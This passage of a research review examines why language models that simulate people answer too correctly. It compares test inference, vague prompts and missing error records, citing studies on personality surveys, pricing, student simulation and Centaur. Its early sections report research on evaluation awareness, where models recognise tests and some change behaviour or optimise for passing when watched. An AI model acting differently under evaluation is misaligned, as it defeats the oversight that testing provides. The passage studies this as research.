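The best-known measurement comes from *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025), in which models classified transcripts as evaluation or real use. Performance was measured by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen evaluation is rated more likely to be an evaluation than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) reports that the leading models reached about 0.83 and people about 0.92.

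Open models do less well. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 open models on 500 of the chat transcripts. The best, Qwen3-14B, reached an AUC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people on this part of the data, and 13 of the 37 were not reliably better than chance. Instruction tuning raised the AUC by 0.05 to 0.17 within a model family, while a tenfold increase in size went with a gain of only about 0.07. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports a regular increase with size, but it used probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, which can find distinctions that the model doesn't use in its answers.

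A probe trained to separate benchmark questions from real requests may also learn only the difference in layout, since most real requests look like chat and most benchmark questions don't. Devbunova checked this with real user requests that another model had rewritten as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. A probe trained in the usual way on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classed 94.5% of these requests as evaluations, but none of the conversational test items. Rewriting the requests in an academic tone, without the benchmark layout, had almost no effect.

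When Devbunova trained the probe on all combinations of layout and purpose, it wrongly flagged only 7.2% of the rewritten requests and recognized all the conversational test items. The model's internal activity therefore seems to contain some information about purpose as well. But the conversational test items all came from one dialogue dataset, so the probe may have learned to recognize that dataset.

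The models' own judgments show a similar weakness. Nayan and colleagues measured a best AUC of 0.622 on Devbunova's prompts, and Gemma 2 9B's AUC fell from 0.676 to 0.508, close to chance. Some models classified nearly every prompt in benchmark format as an evaluation, whatever its origin.

The first version of test inference requires only that the model be sensitive to format. Four lettered options suggest that there is an answer key, whether or not anyone is evaluating the model. These results remove part of the evidence for the second version, since a model may recognize multiple-choice questions without detecting that it is being evaluated.

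### Recognition at different stages of training

The two versions also differ on when the effect should begin. If the model infers an answer key from the look of the text, base models should do it too. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found that probes could separate evaluation prompts from real ones in the base versions of Olmo 3, and that the separation became clearer after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example responses. They built their probe from pairs of sentences that differed only in whether the model was talking to a user or an evaluator, so it wasn't trained on layout. But they tested it on benchmark questions and real chats, which differ in both layout and purpose.

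Heidari and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 look for signs of evaluation awareness in answers to questions from an honesty test. The table gives the share of answers in which GPT-5.4 found at least a weak or ambiguous sign.

| Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After reasoning training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.9% | 3.4% | 3.8% | 6.1% |

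Post-training made such remarks more common, though they stayed rare. The probe's score for a prompt correlated only weakly with the judge's score for the answer (at most 0.19 in absolute value), so a model may internally represent a prompt as a test even when the pupil it simulates never mentions one.

The increase is larger on safety tests. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, found that Olmo 3 models remarked on being tested about equally often after supervised fine-tuning and after preference training, but far more often after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. This reinforcement learning resembles the reasoning training that caused the largest loss of fit to human answers in Psych-201. The second version of test inference would explain why similar training produces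 both effects, but so would a habit of answering correctly, with the remarks about tests as a by-product.

### When models infer a personality survey

*Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (Salecha, Ireland and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest case of answers changing as a test becomes more obvious. The researchers gave models a 100-item questionnaire on the Big Five, the personality traits that psychologists measure most often. They varied how many items the model saw at once and started a new session for each batch, so a model that saw twenty items had much more evidence that it was taking a survey than a model that saw only one.

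As the number of items per batch rose from one to twenty, GPT-4's answers moved towards the socially desirable end on all five traits. On a five-point scale, its score for neuroticism fell from 2.87 to 2.02 and its score for conscientiousness rose from 3.25 to 4.20. The average change was 1.20 standard deviations of the human population. When batches grew from one item to ten, Llama 3 shifted by 0.98 standard deviations, but Llama 2 by only 0.18.

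Two further checks connect the shift to recognition of the survey. Given five randomly chosen items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify the source as a personality survey over 90% of the time, while PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5, which shifted less than GPT-4, could do so about half the time. When Salecha and colleagues told GPT-4 that it was completing a Big Five survey, a single item shifted its answers about as much as five items did, so the model probably wasn't just keeping its answers consistent with earlier ones in the batch. Paraphrasing the items left the bias about the same, so it doesn't depend on the exact wording of a familiar questionnaire.

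But personality scales have desirable answers rather than correct ones, and the models were not simulating anyone. People also present themselves favourably in such surveys, so a pure predictor that assigned a higher probability to the text being a survey form might shift its answers in the same direction. The result therefore shows that inferring a test can change a model's answers, but not which version of the view is true.

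*The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, named after people's tendency to behave differently when observed, is closer to the second version. It reports that reasoning models sometimes change their behaviour when they detect an evaluation, and that this can lead them to optimize for passing the test. Its experiments focus on safety, as do many studies of evaluation awareness.

Even there, the effect of mentioning a test is hard to isolate. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models harmful requests. The models complied with 18.0% of the original requests, 13.2% when the prompt added that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when it added instead that the situation was real. These nearly opposite descriptions reduced compliance by about the same amount, which suggests that the models may have been responding more to the added seriousness than to the mention of a grader.

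This evidence applies even less directly to simulated people answering factual questions. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), reviewing earlier work, reports that models are more sensitive to safety tests than to capability tests, and that recognizing an evaluation is distinct from tending to act on that recognition. A quiz about bones is a capability test, and the model may not take it for a test at all.

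### Accuracy after suppressing recognition

If recognizing a test makes a model try harder to be right, suppressing the recognition should lower its accuracy. An experiment by Feng and colleagues can be used to check this. They identified the neurons whose activity differed most between sentences in which a model remarked on a test and the rest of its reasoning, then held 5,000 of them at their usual level in the rest of the reasoning. In the main experiments, this reduced the share of runs in which models remarked on a test from between 12.6% and 51.8% to at most 1.4%. Scores on a probe for unspoken awareness also fell.

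The table shows accuracy on graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond), mathematics problems (MATH-500) and tasks with precise instructions (IFEval). The control held an equal number of randomly chosen neurons fixed.

| Model and benchmark | No change | Test-related neurons held fixed | Random neurons held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, GPQA-Diamond | 66.0% | 66.8% | 66.5% |
| QwQ-32B, MATH-500 | 84.0% | 84.0% | 86.5% |
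| QwQ-32B, IFEval | 86.7% | 88.1% | 86.0% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B, GPQA-Diamond | 61.1% | 63.3% | 65.8% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B, MATH-500 | 91.4% | 90.9% | 91.5% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B, IFEval | 95.2% | 96.5% | 95.9% |

Accuracy barely changed. With up to 100 questions per benchmark and two runs of each, the experiment could have missed a difference of a few points, but not one as large as the gap between simulated and real pupils. The intervention was strong enough to change other behaviour, since QwQ-32B refused fewer harmful requests. Feng and colleagues attribute about half of that drop to the neurons' direct contribution to refusal, and only 4% to 10% to the absence of remarks about tests.

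The result is evidence against the idea that models must recognize a test to answer well, but it is weaker evidence about role-play. On a science benchmark, the model answers as itself and should try to answer correctly whether or not it is being tested. When a model simulates a pupil, suppressing test recognition might allow it to make the pupil's mistakes. The neurons were also identified from reasoning about harmful requests, so they may detect safety tests better than school tests. No published study appears to have suppressed test recognition while a model played a fallible person, which would be the most useful test of the second version.

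### The same question inside a conversation

Another approach is to change the context of the question without changing the model. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports how accurately Gemma 3 27B answered the same questions with and without a preceding conversation.

| Questions | No context | After a conversation about consciousness | After a conversation about chakras |
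|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not reported |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not reported | 0% |

Accuracy on general facts fell by only four points when the questions followed a conversation on an unrelated subject. If the model answered correctly mainly because the bare questions looked like an exam, accuracy should have fallen much more. The small drop fits a general habit of answering correctly better than it fits the view that the model takes the prompt for a test. However, the questions may still have looked like quiz items at the end of the conversation, and nobody had asked the model to play a person who would not know the answers.

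Gemma's accuracy also depended on context. Its accuracy on chakras fell sharply once a conversation had made other answers fitting, and its accuracy on general facts fell to 11.8% under a prompt named "opposite day". So a strong enough context can outweigh whatever favours the true answer. It is harder to explain why a description of an ordinary person is so often too weak to do this.

### Prompts that announce a fallible person

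A good predictor should use everything in the prompt, and many simulation prompts include an explicit warning that the person may be wrong. Balog and Bakken's prompt included one and described the test as a fifth-grader's. The natural continuation is a fifth-grader's answers, including mistakes, yet none of the six models scored below 95.6%. Writing the instructions entirely in Norwegian did not help, so combining English instructions with a Norwegian pupil did not cause the high scores.

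Bayes' rule shows how strongly the prompt would have to suggest a test. To produce GPT-5.4's score, the predictor would need to put a weight of about 92% on an answer key after reading the whole prompt, which is odds of about 11 to 1. Suppose a description like Balog and Bakken's is 100 times as common before real pupils' answers as before an answer key. The rest of the prompt would then have to favour the answer key by about 1,100 to 1. Such confidence is hard to justify from a question and a few options, because real pupils answer questions in the same format.

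Defenders of the first version can reply that the factor of 100 is far too high. Records of real pupils' answers do not begin with "You are simulating a 5th-grade student". Text of that kind comes mostly from prompts written for language models, and the answers that follow it in training data may come from other models or from people demonstrating a correct response. The sentence meant to indicate a fallible child could then be further evidence of an AI test. This is a reasonable guess about recent training data, but it would not apply to davinci, whose training text contained few such prompts. When given Aher and colleagues' quiz questions, davinci did not converge on the correct answers.

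Results on Psych-201 also count against the first version. The transcripts include the participant's earlier mistakes, so a model that began by treating the document as an answer key should stop doing so after a few errors. Yet post-training lowered the fit there too, which means that misidentifying the document is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

If the second version were right, telling the model that there is no test might help. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model that researchers had trained to write a marker whenever it recognized an evaluation. When the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) included a statement that the scenario was not an evaluation, the marker almost disappeared. A statement that the model was in deployment had much less effect, perhaps because a deployed model can still be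 evaluated. The habit of writing the marker was artificial, and ordinary models may believe such denials less readily, but the result suggests that the wording of a reframed prompt will matter.

### Recognizing the experiment

Inferring that the prompt is a test can also make a model's simulation more human. The same question may appear in a maths exam, where the solution follows it, and in an article about a study of human reasoning, which goes on to report how most people got it wrong. A model that recognizes a famous psychology study might therefore recall the published human error and give it as its answer. Some studies find that simulation improves when the prompt reveals the experiment's design.

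This could explain why Aher and colleagues found human-like behaviour in their experiments on obedience and unfair offers, which followed well-known studies, but not in the one on general knowledge. The general-knowledge questions would look the same in any quiz, so they don't point to a particular study. If so, the model's behaviour depends on which kind of test it infers, and making a prompt look more like a psychology experiment could bring back the human-like mistakes.

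## The view that the prompt does not say whose errors to predict

A prompt can make it clear that a person is answering without specifying what kind of person. Aher and colleagues asked for Ms. Huang's guess at the number of bones in the body, and Ms. Huang could be a nurse, a retired accountant or a textbook character who exists to state the fact. Their wording ruled out someone who had just looked the number up, but a less careful prompt would not. These people make different errors, and a model that can't tell which of them is answering has to average over them all. Supporters of this view therefore blame the prompt. The researcher wanted the errors of a random sample of adults, but the prompt described a much wider range of speakers.

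This explanation requires only that enough of the people who fit the prompt are well informed, whereas test inference requires an answer key. It is also easy to check, because if it is right, accuracy should fall to a person's level once the prompt specifies that person's errors as the ones to predict.

However, a vague prompt doesn't by itself explain why simulated people know too much, because "a person" could be a toddler or someone joking as well as a nurse. Supporters of this view also have to assume that the people who answer factual questions in text are mostly well informed.

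### One prompt for two questions

The most developed version of the argument comes from marketing research. Gui and Toubia (2025), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, define a prompting strategy as a rule that assigns a prompt to each question a researcher might want answered. They call a strategy ambiguous if it assigns the same prompt to two questions with different correct answers.

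They then prove that no model can answer both correctly. The questions, q₁ and q₂, have different correct answers, a₁ and a₂, but share the same prompt, p. A model gives one answer to each prompt, f(p). If f(p) = a₁, the model is right about q₁ and wrong about q₂. Improving the model would not help, because the prompt lacks the information needed to tell the questions apart.

For human errors, q₁ might be "What would a randomly chosen adult say the number of bones is, without looking it up?" and q₂ might be "How many bones are there?" The answers differ because the human crowd's median guess was too low. A researcher who uses one prompt for both questions will get a misleading answer to one of them.

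In the proof, an answer is a single value, but a language model can spread its probability over several. A predictor unsure whether the question was q₁ or q₂ would give a blend of human guesses and correct answers. The proof also doesn't establish which question a model will answer. Ambiguity can therefore explain why a simulation misses its target, but further assumptions are needed to explain why so many simulated crowds agree on the correct answer.

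### Observed prices and set prices

In Gui and Toubia's example, a language model is told the price of a product and asked whether the customer buys it. The question could be about what customers do when the price happens to be five dollars, or what they do when a researcher sets it to five dollars. In real shops, a high price comes with other things, such as an expensive neighbourhood or higher-priced rival brands. When a researcher sets the price at random, none of these change with it. The probabilities of purchase in the two cases are usually written P(Y | D) and P(Y | do(D)), where Y is the purchase, D is the price, and "do" means that somebody fixed the price regardless of everything else.

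Gui and Toubia tested whether a model fills in such background by having GPT-4o-mini complete blanks in a shopping scenario. When the current price was higher, the model gave a higher price for the customer's last purchase, a higher price for a competing product and a later expiry date. These are reasonable guesses about ordinary shops, but they spoil the experiment's comparison because the simulated customers' situations then differ in more than the current price.

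The main test used 40 grocery and household products at 11 prices each, from zero to twice the regular price. Gui and Toubia drew 50 answers from the model for each product at each price. They also surveyed 1,000 people, chosen to represent the US population, and kept 991 after attention checks. Each person saw every product once, at a random price. Fewer people bought as prices rose, but the model's simulated purchases first rose and then fell, even when the researchers left out the price of zero.

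Gui and Toubia then described the experiment's design in the prompt. They told the model that the price was drawn uniformly at random between two limits, and that the customer saw only one price and did not know about the draw. The table gives the mean absolute error, the average gap between the simulated and the real share of buyers. They trained the fine-tuned models on three groups of products and tested them on a fourth.

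| Version of GPT-4o-mini | Design hidden in the test | Design revealed in the test |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.532 | 0.397 |
| Fine-tuned on human answers, design hidden | 0.134 | 0.128 |
| Fine-tuned on human answers, design revealed | 0.130 | 0.113 |

Revealing the design also helped every other GPT model in the comparison, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1, with improvements ranging from 1% to over 60%. An error of 0.397 is still very large. A program that always predicted that half of the people would buy could never be off by more than 0.5, and the untuned model's error with the design hidden was larger than that.

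Fine-tuning with the design hidden removed 95% as much error as the best combination. Ambiguity may still have been more than a minor problem, because fine-tuning can also reduce ambiguity. A model trained on the same prompt followed by thousands of survey answers learns which question the prompt stands for.

A further experiment separates the two better. Gui and Toubia added 10,000 similarly formatted records of Amazon purchases to the training data. None of the records showed somebody deciding against buying. The model trained with the design hidden then had an error of 0.233 in the hidden-design test, up from 0.134. When the researchers revealed the design to the same model, its error was only 0.126. The model had kept what it learned from the survey, but the vague prompt did not elicit it. This is the clearest sign in the paper that an unclear prompt can hide a model's ability.

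### Purchases and the change of role

A decision to buy crisps has no right answer, so the simulation in this experiment cannot be too correct. The experiment shows that a model may answer a different question from the one the researcher intended. Gui and Toubia did not test whether the same confusion makes a simulated child know too much.

The prompt that revealed the design also changed the model's role from a customer to an expert in predicting customer behaviour. An expert forecaster has a reason to consider people who decide against buying, even without knowing how the prices arose. The improvement from 0.532 to 0.397 may therefore come partly or wholly from the new role. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) varies the role as a separate condition, using one prompt to have the model answer as a person from a given country and another to have it predict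 how such a person would answer. A price experiment could keep the customer role and add only the information that the prices were drawn at random.

Giving a model a forecasting role does not always help, and in one study it worked less well than having models role-play pupils. Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Take Out Your Calculators*, asked open models directly what percentage of American pupils would solve a given maths question. The estimates were almost unrelated to the real percentages, with correlations between -0.14 and 0.14, and GPT-4o did little better. When open models played individual pupils, the share of simulated pupils who solved a question correlated with the real share at 0.40 to 0.78.

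### When more detail makes the simulation worse

If the prompt gives too little detail about the person, the obvious remedy is to add more. Gui and Toubia tried this with 500 simulated shoppers for Coca-Cola. They gave each one an age, an income and other details, and added that a competing product cost $8.26. The simulated shoppers then bought Coca-Cola when it cost $8.26 or less, and didn't when it cost more. Real shoppers often ignore the competitor's price.

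Psychologists call this focalism, giving too much weight to whatever a description mentions. In a study with people, a researcher can record the competing price and allow for it in the analysis without drawing participants' attention to it. In a simulation, the price has to go into the prompt, where it is one of the few details the prompt gives about the shop.

Gui and Toubia repeated the exercise with a panel of real people who had answered the same price questions and many others. They began with 14 demographic facts about each person and added psychological traits step by step.

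| Facts in the prompt | Latest additions | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Age, education, income and other demographics | 0.225 |
| 15 | How readily the person spends money | 0.097 |
| 17 | Impatience about money (two measures) | 0.099 |
| 18 | Dislike of risk | 0.141 |
| 21 | Dislike of losses, financial literacy, skill with numbers | 0.171 |
| 25 | Three decision habits and environmental attitudes | 0.203 |
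| 30 | The Big Five personality traits | 0.193 |

Adding one relevant fact cut the error by more than half, and adding more facts then undid most of that gain. Gui and Toubia suggest that the model gave the extra facts more weight than shoppers do. But they added the facts in only one order, so the error could have risen because of the number of facts or because of particular ones, such as attitude to risk.

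The same problem could arise with mistakes. If a prompt says that a pupil finds fractions hard, the model may have the pupil fail every question that contains a fraction and answer all the others correctly. The simulated pupil would then be too weak on fractions and too strong on other topics, so the average score might look right even though the pattern of errors was wrong.

### Real people's details in Psych-201

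Binz and colleagues used Psych-201 to test whether true details about a person improve predictions of that person's answers. They placed a short interview before each transcript about the person's age, gender, nationality, education, clinical diagnoses and questionnaire scores, where available. The effect on the fit to human answers ranged from d = -0.02 for an instruction-tuned Llama model with 3 billion parameters to d = 0.02 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model. The largest gain was less than a fifth of the average loss of fit from instruction tuning.

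The result was much the same for base models, so post-training cannot be the only reason the details had so little effect. It also held in developmental experiments, where people of different ages are known to behave differently. Similarly, in *PHORECAST* (2025), which concerns individual reactions to public health messages, hiding seven demographic facts at random lowered accuracy by only about 2%. The near-unanimous answers that Park and colleagues found also persisted when the demographic details were changed.

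This is evidence against the idea that a few more facts about the person would fix a simulation, but it is weaker than it looks from the numbers. After fifty trials of a transcript, a model has already seen how fast the participant learns and which mistakes they make, so the participant's age may add nothing. A typical simulation prompt has no such record. A fairer comparison would use only the first response in each session, before the model has seen any of the participant's behaviour.

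A perfect predictor might also gain little from these details, because age and education predict the answers of groups better than one individual's answer to one question. Binz and colleagues accept that such descriptions have produced human-like answers at the level of populations, where many too-correct simulations occur.

### Weak and strong students on command

A person's skill should affect mistakes much more directly than nationality does. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior*, a news report on Psych-201, mentions another study in which models told to be weak or strong learners changed their accuracy by less than a percentage point. An earlier report by the same outlet, *The curse of knowledge means smarter AI models aren't better at understanding*, identifies the source as Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student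 Struggles?*

Li and colleagues gave 21 models questions from the US medical licensing exam, a Cambridge test of English reading, and both parts of the SAT, an American college admission test. The prompt for a weak pupil in the maths exam described the model only as a student taking the exam and "a weak student with low-level math proficiency". The model then had to answer step by step. The table shows some of the results, including the largest drop.

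| Model and exam | No role | Weak student | Strong student |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, SAT maths | 92.4% | 91.4% | 92.3% |
| GPT-5, SAT reading and writing | 97.6% | 97.8% | 97.7% |
| GPT-4.1, SAT reading and writing | 88.8% | 91.5% | 90.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, Cambridge reading | 78.3% | 81.2% | 80.3% |
| Llama 2 13B, medical exam | 77.5% | 72.0% | 76.8% |

The typical change was less than a percentage point, but accuracy moved by more than a point in 24 of the 84 comparisons between a weak-student role and no role. The weak-student role lowered accuracy in 47 comparisons and raised it in 35, and the average change was a drop of about 0.2 percentage points.

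Many of these models made no more mistakes when asked to answer as a weak student than as a strong one. Defenders of the open-prompt view can object that "weak student" is vague. Li and colleagues deliberately kept the description short to see how the models would interpret it, and they gave no examples of real students' errors. Even a weak candidate for a medical licence knows a great deal of medicine. But this vagueness should affect only the size of the drop in accuracy, because every reading of "weak" implies more mistakes than "strong" does.

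Li and colleagues conclude that the models' aim to be correct overrides the role they are given. Their results fit that conclusion, but the instruction to work step by step also encouraged the models to reason carefully through every question, which a struggling pupil is unlikely to do.

Fuller descriptions of skill work better. Acquaye and colleagues used the four levels of the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a US testing programme that describes what pupils at each level can do. They simulated classes of 300 pupils for 631 maths questions from grades 4, 8 and 12. Simulated accuracy rose from the lowest level to the highest, and simulated pupils at the lower levels hedged more, with phrases such as "I guess".

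The high correlations with real pupils' results do not show that the simulated pupils made enough mistakes, because a class that scored twenty points too high on every question could still rank the questions perfectly by difficulty. The simulated pupils also tended to make the wrong mistakes. Their most popular wrong option matched the real pupils' for only 31% to 47% of the questions, when chance would give 20% to 25%. The prompt specified how able the pupil was, but that was not enough to determine which error the pupil would make.

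Two other results from the same study are hard to explain on the open-prompt view. First, models that were worse at maths generally simulated pupils better. Gemma 2 27B, which solved 74% of the questions without a role to play, reached the highest correlation of any single model, while Llama 3.3 70B, which solved 92%, did relatively poorly. Both had the same prompts, so the wording alone cannot account for the difference. Second, adding a random student number to each prompt raised one model's correlation for grade 4 from 0.62 to 0.66, and using varied first names raised it to 0.72. A random number gives no information about the pupil, so some of the gain must have come from something other than knowing whose errors to predict.

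### The person's own earlier answers

A person's earlier answers should narrow down the prediction far more than a label does. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, tested this with opinions. They asked 391 people in the UK for their views on a universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs. The participants rated their agreement on a five-point scale, read three Reddit comments, and rated it again. Six models then predicted each person's second rating.

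Five of the six models showed no systematic lean towards agreement or disagreement when they had the person's real first rating. All six failed when they had to infer that rating from the person's demographics, personality and familiarity with the topic. Removing the demographics and personality from the prompt made no consistent difference in the three models that Pohl and colleagues tested this way.

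The success with real first ratings is not very impressive, because people often kept their original view and a program that copied the first rating would also have done fairly well. The models' predictions for individuals still missed by 0.64 to 0.90 points on average. And since opinions have no correct answer, a model could not fail here by knowing too much. Like the price experiment, the study found that information close to the task helps and general background mostly doesn't.

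A model may not reproduce human mistakes even when it has a long record of a person's answers. Peng and colleagues' digital twins had such a record and still seemed all-knowing. This is hard to explain by a vague prompt, because few prompts could give more information about whose errors to predict. The record might have worked better if it had consisted of mistakes on the same kind of question.

Code offers a test of that idea. If a model infers the author's skill from the text so far, it should write worse code after a beginning that contains a bug. In *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023), four models were tested on one set of tasks with different beginnings. They completed 41.1% to 54.9% of programs correctly from a sound beginning, but only 0.5% to 3.1% when the beginning contained a potential bug. With no beginning, they wrote 3.9% to 9.3%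 of the programs correctly.

A flawless continuation of a faulty program usually gives a faulty program, unless it works around the fault, so this result does not show that the models imitate a careless programmer. The paper conjectures that the models overlook small changes in the code, or fall back on common patterns and fail to get past the bug. To show imitation, a study would have to count new mistakes in the part the model wrote.

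Later work shows that models can produce errors when prompted to. *Synthetic Students* (2024) had models insert bugs into correct code and compared the bugs with those of real computing students. When the prompt included no information about the students' bugs, 68.8% of the models' bugs were of kinds outside the students' distribution. When the prompt included the types of bugs and their frequencies, the models' distribution no longer differed significantly from the students'. This supports the open-prompt view, because the models could make mistakes and mainly lacked information about which ones to make. But a researcher who already knows how often students make each mistake has little need for a simulation. The models also often marked the bug with a comment, which a student who had overlooked it could not have done.

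Models also reproduce bugs that nobody asks for. *Model See, Model Do?* (2026) compared how often code models generated the buggy and the corrected version of the same code, depending on which versions their training data contained. The data held fewer bugs than fixes overall, but the models generated the buggy versions much more often, whichever versions they had seen. They did so most often where the data contained only the bug. Many of these bugs were small mistakes by programmers that testing had missed. So a model can repeat human errors without a description of the person who made them, and how often it does so depends partly on which errors its training data contains.

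## The view that training data hold too few recorded errors

If models repeat the bugs in their training data, they may leave out other human mistakes because those mistakes never reached the data. On this view, the model is still a pure predictor of what people write, which is more accurate than what they think. A simulated adult who gives the exact melting point of aluminium resembles the adults who have written that figure down, most of whom probably looked it up.

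### How mistakes drop out of text

People who don't know a figure usually write nothing or look it up first. Writers and editors also correct drafts before publication. Once the right value is public, people copy it onto many other pages, while wrong guesses differ from one another and seldom spread.

Nobody appears to have measured how many errors this filter removes. The closest thing researchers have studied is reporting bias, a mismatch between how often things happen and how often people write about them. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) gives examples from earlier work: writers may seldom mention that grass is green, because readers assume it, and news stories mention plane crashes far more often than motorcycle crashes.

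Reporting bias doesn't always favour the truth. People tend to write about the unusual, so a striking misconception may get more attention than its number of believers would justify, while a dull wrong guess about the number of bones in the body goes unrecorded. A model may also learn things that are rare in text. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) asked language models for the typical colours of objects and concluded that very large models can overcome some kinds of reporting bias.

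Supporters of this view may have any of three shortages in mind.

| What the data lack | What the model then cannot do |
|---|---|
| The errors themselves | Know which wrong answers people give |
| Labels that show who made them | Give a ten-year-old's errors to a ten-year-old and a student's to a student |
| The steps that led to them | Work out which error a person would make on a new question |

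Some collections include details about errors that ordinary text lacks. *StudentSim* uses a large database of essays by people learning English. For each error, the database gives the learner's words, the correction and one of fifteen categories. In "I go to school yesterday", it would record "go", "went" and "verb tense". Since the essays come from an online school, a researcher can also connect the errors to the same learner's other work, but the database doesn't record the learner's reasoning.

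Researchers can generate the reasoning steps missing from the training data. Ross and Andreas (2025), in *Learning to Make MISTAKEs*, built synthetic examples of faulty reasoning by requiring the misconception and the wrong answer to be consistent with each other. Models trained on these examples became better at simulating the wrong answers that follow from a given misconception and at inferring the misconception from the answer. If a model can generate useful examples of bad reasoning, a lack of human records does not make it impossible to simulate human errors.

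Training on records of real errors does not always fix the problem either. *SWIM* (2026) trained models on students' essays. The median length fell from 304 words with prompting alone to 158 after training, close to the students' 167. But when the trained model had to write like a weak student, it made 84% fewer grammatical errors than real weak students did. For strong students, it made only 5% fewer. Claude, prompted without such training, came close to the weak students' overall error rate, but mostly by adding spelling and capitalization mistakes to sentences that were too simple.

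### Why a shortage should make a model unsure

The main objection to this view is that a lack of data on people's errors should not make a model confident that people will answer correctly. A predictor is calibrated if its probabilities match how often things happen, so that events it rates at 70% occur 70% of the time. If such a predictor has seen few lay people guess the melting point of aluminium, it should spread its probability over many temperatures. But the crowd simulated by text-davinci-003 agreed on the right answer, 660 °C.

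A simple formula shows what supporters have to add. A predictor with few records of lay people's answers might fill the gap with what it has seen in text as a whole:

estimated share of right answers = (n × share among lay answers + k × share in all text) / (n + k)

Here n is the number of recorded lay answers, and the rest of the text carries as much weight as k lay answers. In an invented example, 5% of lay people know the answer, 98% of all text on the subject gives it correctly, and k is 100. With 10 recorded lay answers, the estimated share of lay people who know the answer is about 90%. With 1,000, it falls to about 13%. But if the rest of the text were evenly divided among ten plausible temperatures, including the correct one, the estimate from 10 lay answers would be about 10%.

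A shortage of recorded errors therefore leads a model to give the correct answer confidently only under two further conditions. First, the correct answer must be by far the most frequent one in text, which is also the starting point for the view that models repeat memorized answers. Second, the model must use text in general as a guide to what lay people would say. The second condition is doubtful for a good predictor, because its training data contain many examples of people being wrong on other subjects. It could use these to predict errors here too, unless it overestimates how rational people are, as people themselves tend to do.

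A better reply from supporters is that the filter removes wrong answers more often than right ones, so even a huge collection of records would overstate how often people are right. The odds of a right answer in the surviving text equal the true odds multiplied by how many times more likely a right answer is to survive than a wrong one. For a predictor of surviving text to turn the Norwegian pupils' 68.7% into GPT-5.4's 97.4%, right answers would have to survive about 17 times as often as wrong ones. Gemini-3.7-Flash's score would require a factor of 30. If only 5% of adults know a figure, 97% accuracy would require a factor of more than 600.

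A factor of 600 is conceivable for a physical constant that thousands of pages repeat, but a factor of 17 is harder to defend for children's answers to a reading test, because editors have no reason to correct those answers before they go into a dataset. Published exercises with answer keys could bias the record that strongly toward correct answers, but this explanation would then be much the same as the claim that the model responds to the prompt as if it were a test.

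Base models fit human answers better than their post-trained versions do, although both learned from the same filtered text. This also counts against the view that training data hold too few recorded errors. Supporters can reply that post-training adds more text in which an assistant answers correctly, making the training data even more one-sided. But that text would also create a habit of answering correctly, so it is hard to tell whether the habit or the shortage of recorded errors explains the failure.

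### Centaur

If missing records cause the problem, supplying them should help, and in one prominent case it did. Centaur is a version of Llama 3.1 70B trained on about 10 million human responses from 160 psychology experiments. Binz and colleagues tested it on Psych-201 tasks that were not in its training data, and its fit to human answers improved by an average of d = 0.28 (standard error 0.10). This gain is twice the average loss from reasoning training, although the standard error is consistent with a true gain from about 0.1 to 0.5.

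Centaur can also reproduce how people differ in their use of a poor strategy. In the two-step task, a first choice usually leads to a particular second stage, where the player may win a reward. A careful player considers how likely each choice is to lead to each stage, while a less careful one repeats whichever choice last led to a reward. According to *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), when Centaur played the task itself, it reproduced the two peaks in the human distribution of strategies, one for each strategy, and the mixtures in between. The paper objects that Centaur has no explicit mechanism for the careful strategy. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition. These objections matter for a theory of the mind, but they may not matter to someone who only wants to predict mistakes.

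A more relevant worry is that Centaur may predict people's behavior without using the task instructions. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested it on the four tasks where it best fitted human behavior. They altered the transcripts in three ways and compared its predictions with those of specialized psychological models.

| Change to the transcript | Tasks on which Centaur beat the psychological models |
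|---|---|
| Instructions removed | 4 of 4 |
| Instructions replaced by an order always to output the letter J | 4 of 4 |
| Everything removed except the participant's key presses | 2 of 4 |

Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues. If it had followed the instruction to choose J, it would have predicted J every time and fitted the participants' choices badly. But those choices were still in the transcript, and many of them were not J. A good predictor would detect within a few trials that the participant was ignoring the instruction.

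The result from the version with only key presses is harder to dismiss. It shows that some of Centaur's success comes from patterns such as a person's tendency to repeat or alternate, which the model can learn without any information about what the mistakes involved. But Centaur fit people significantly better with the original text than with any altered version, so it also used the content of the text. Liu and Ding do not reject the general approach.

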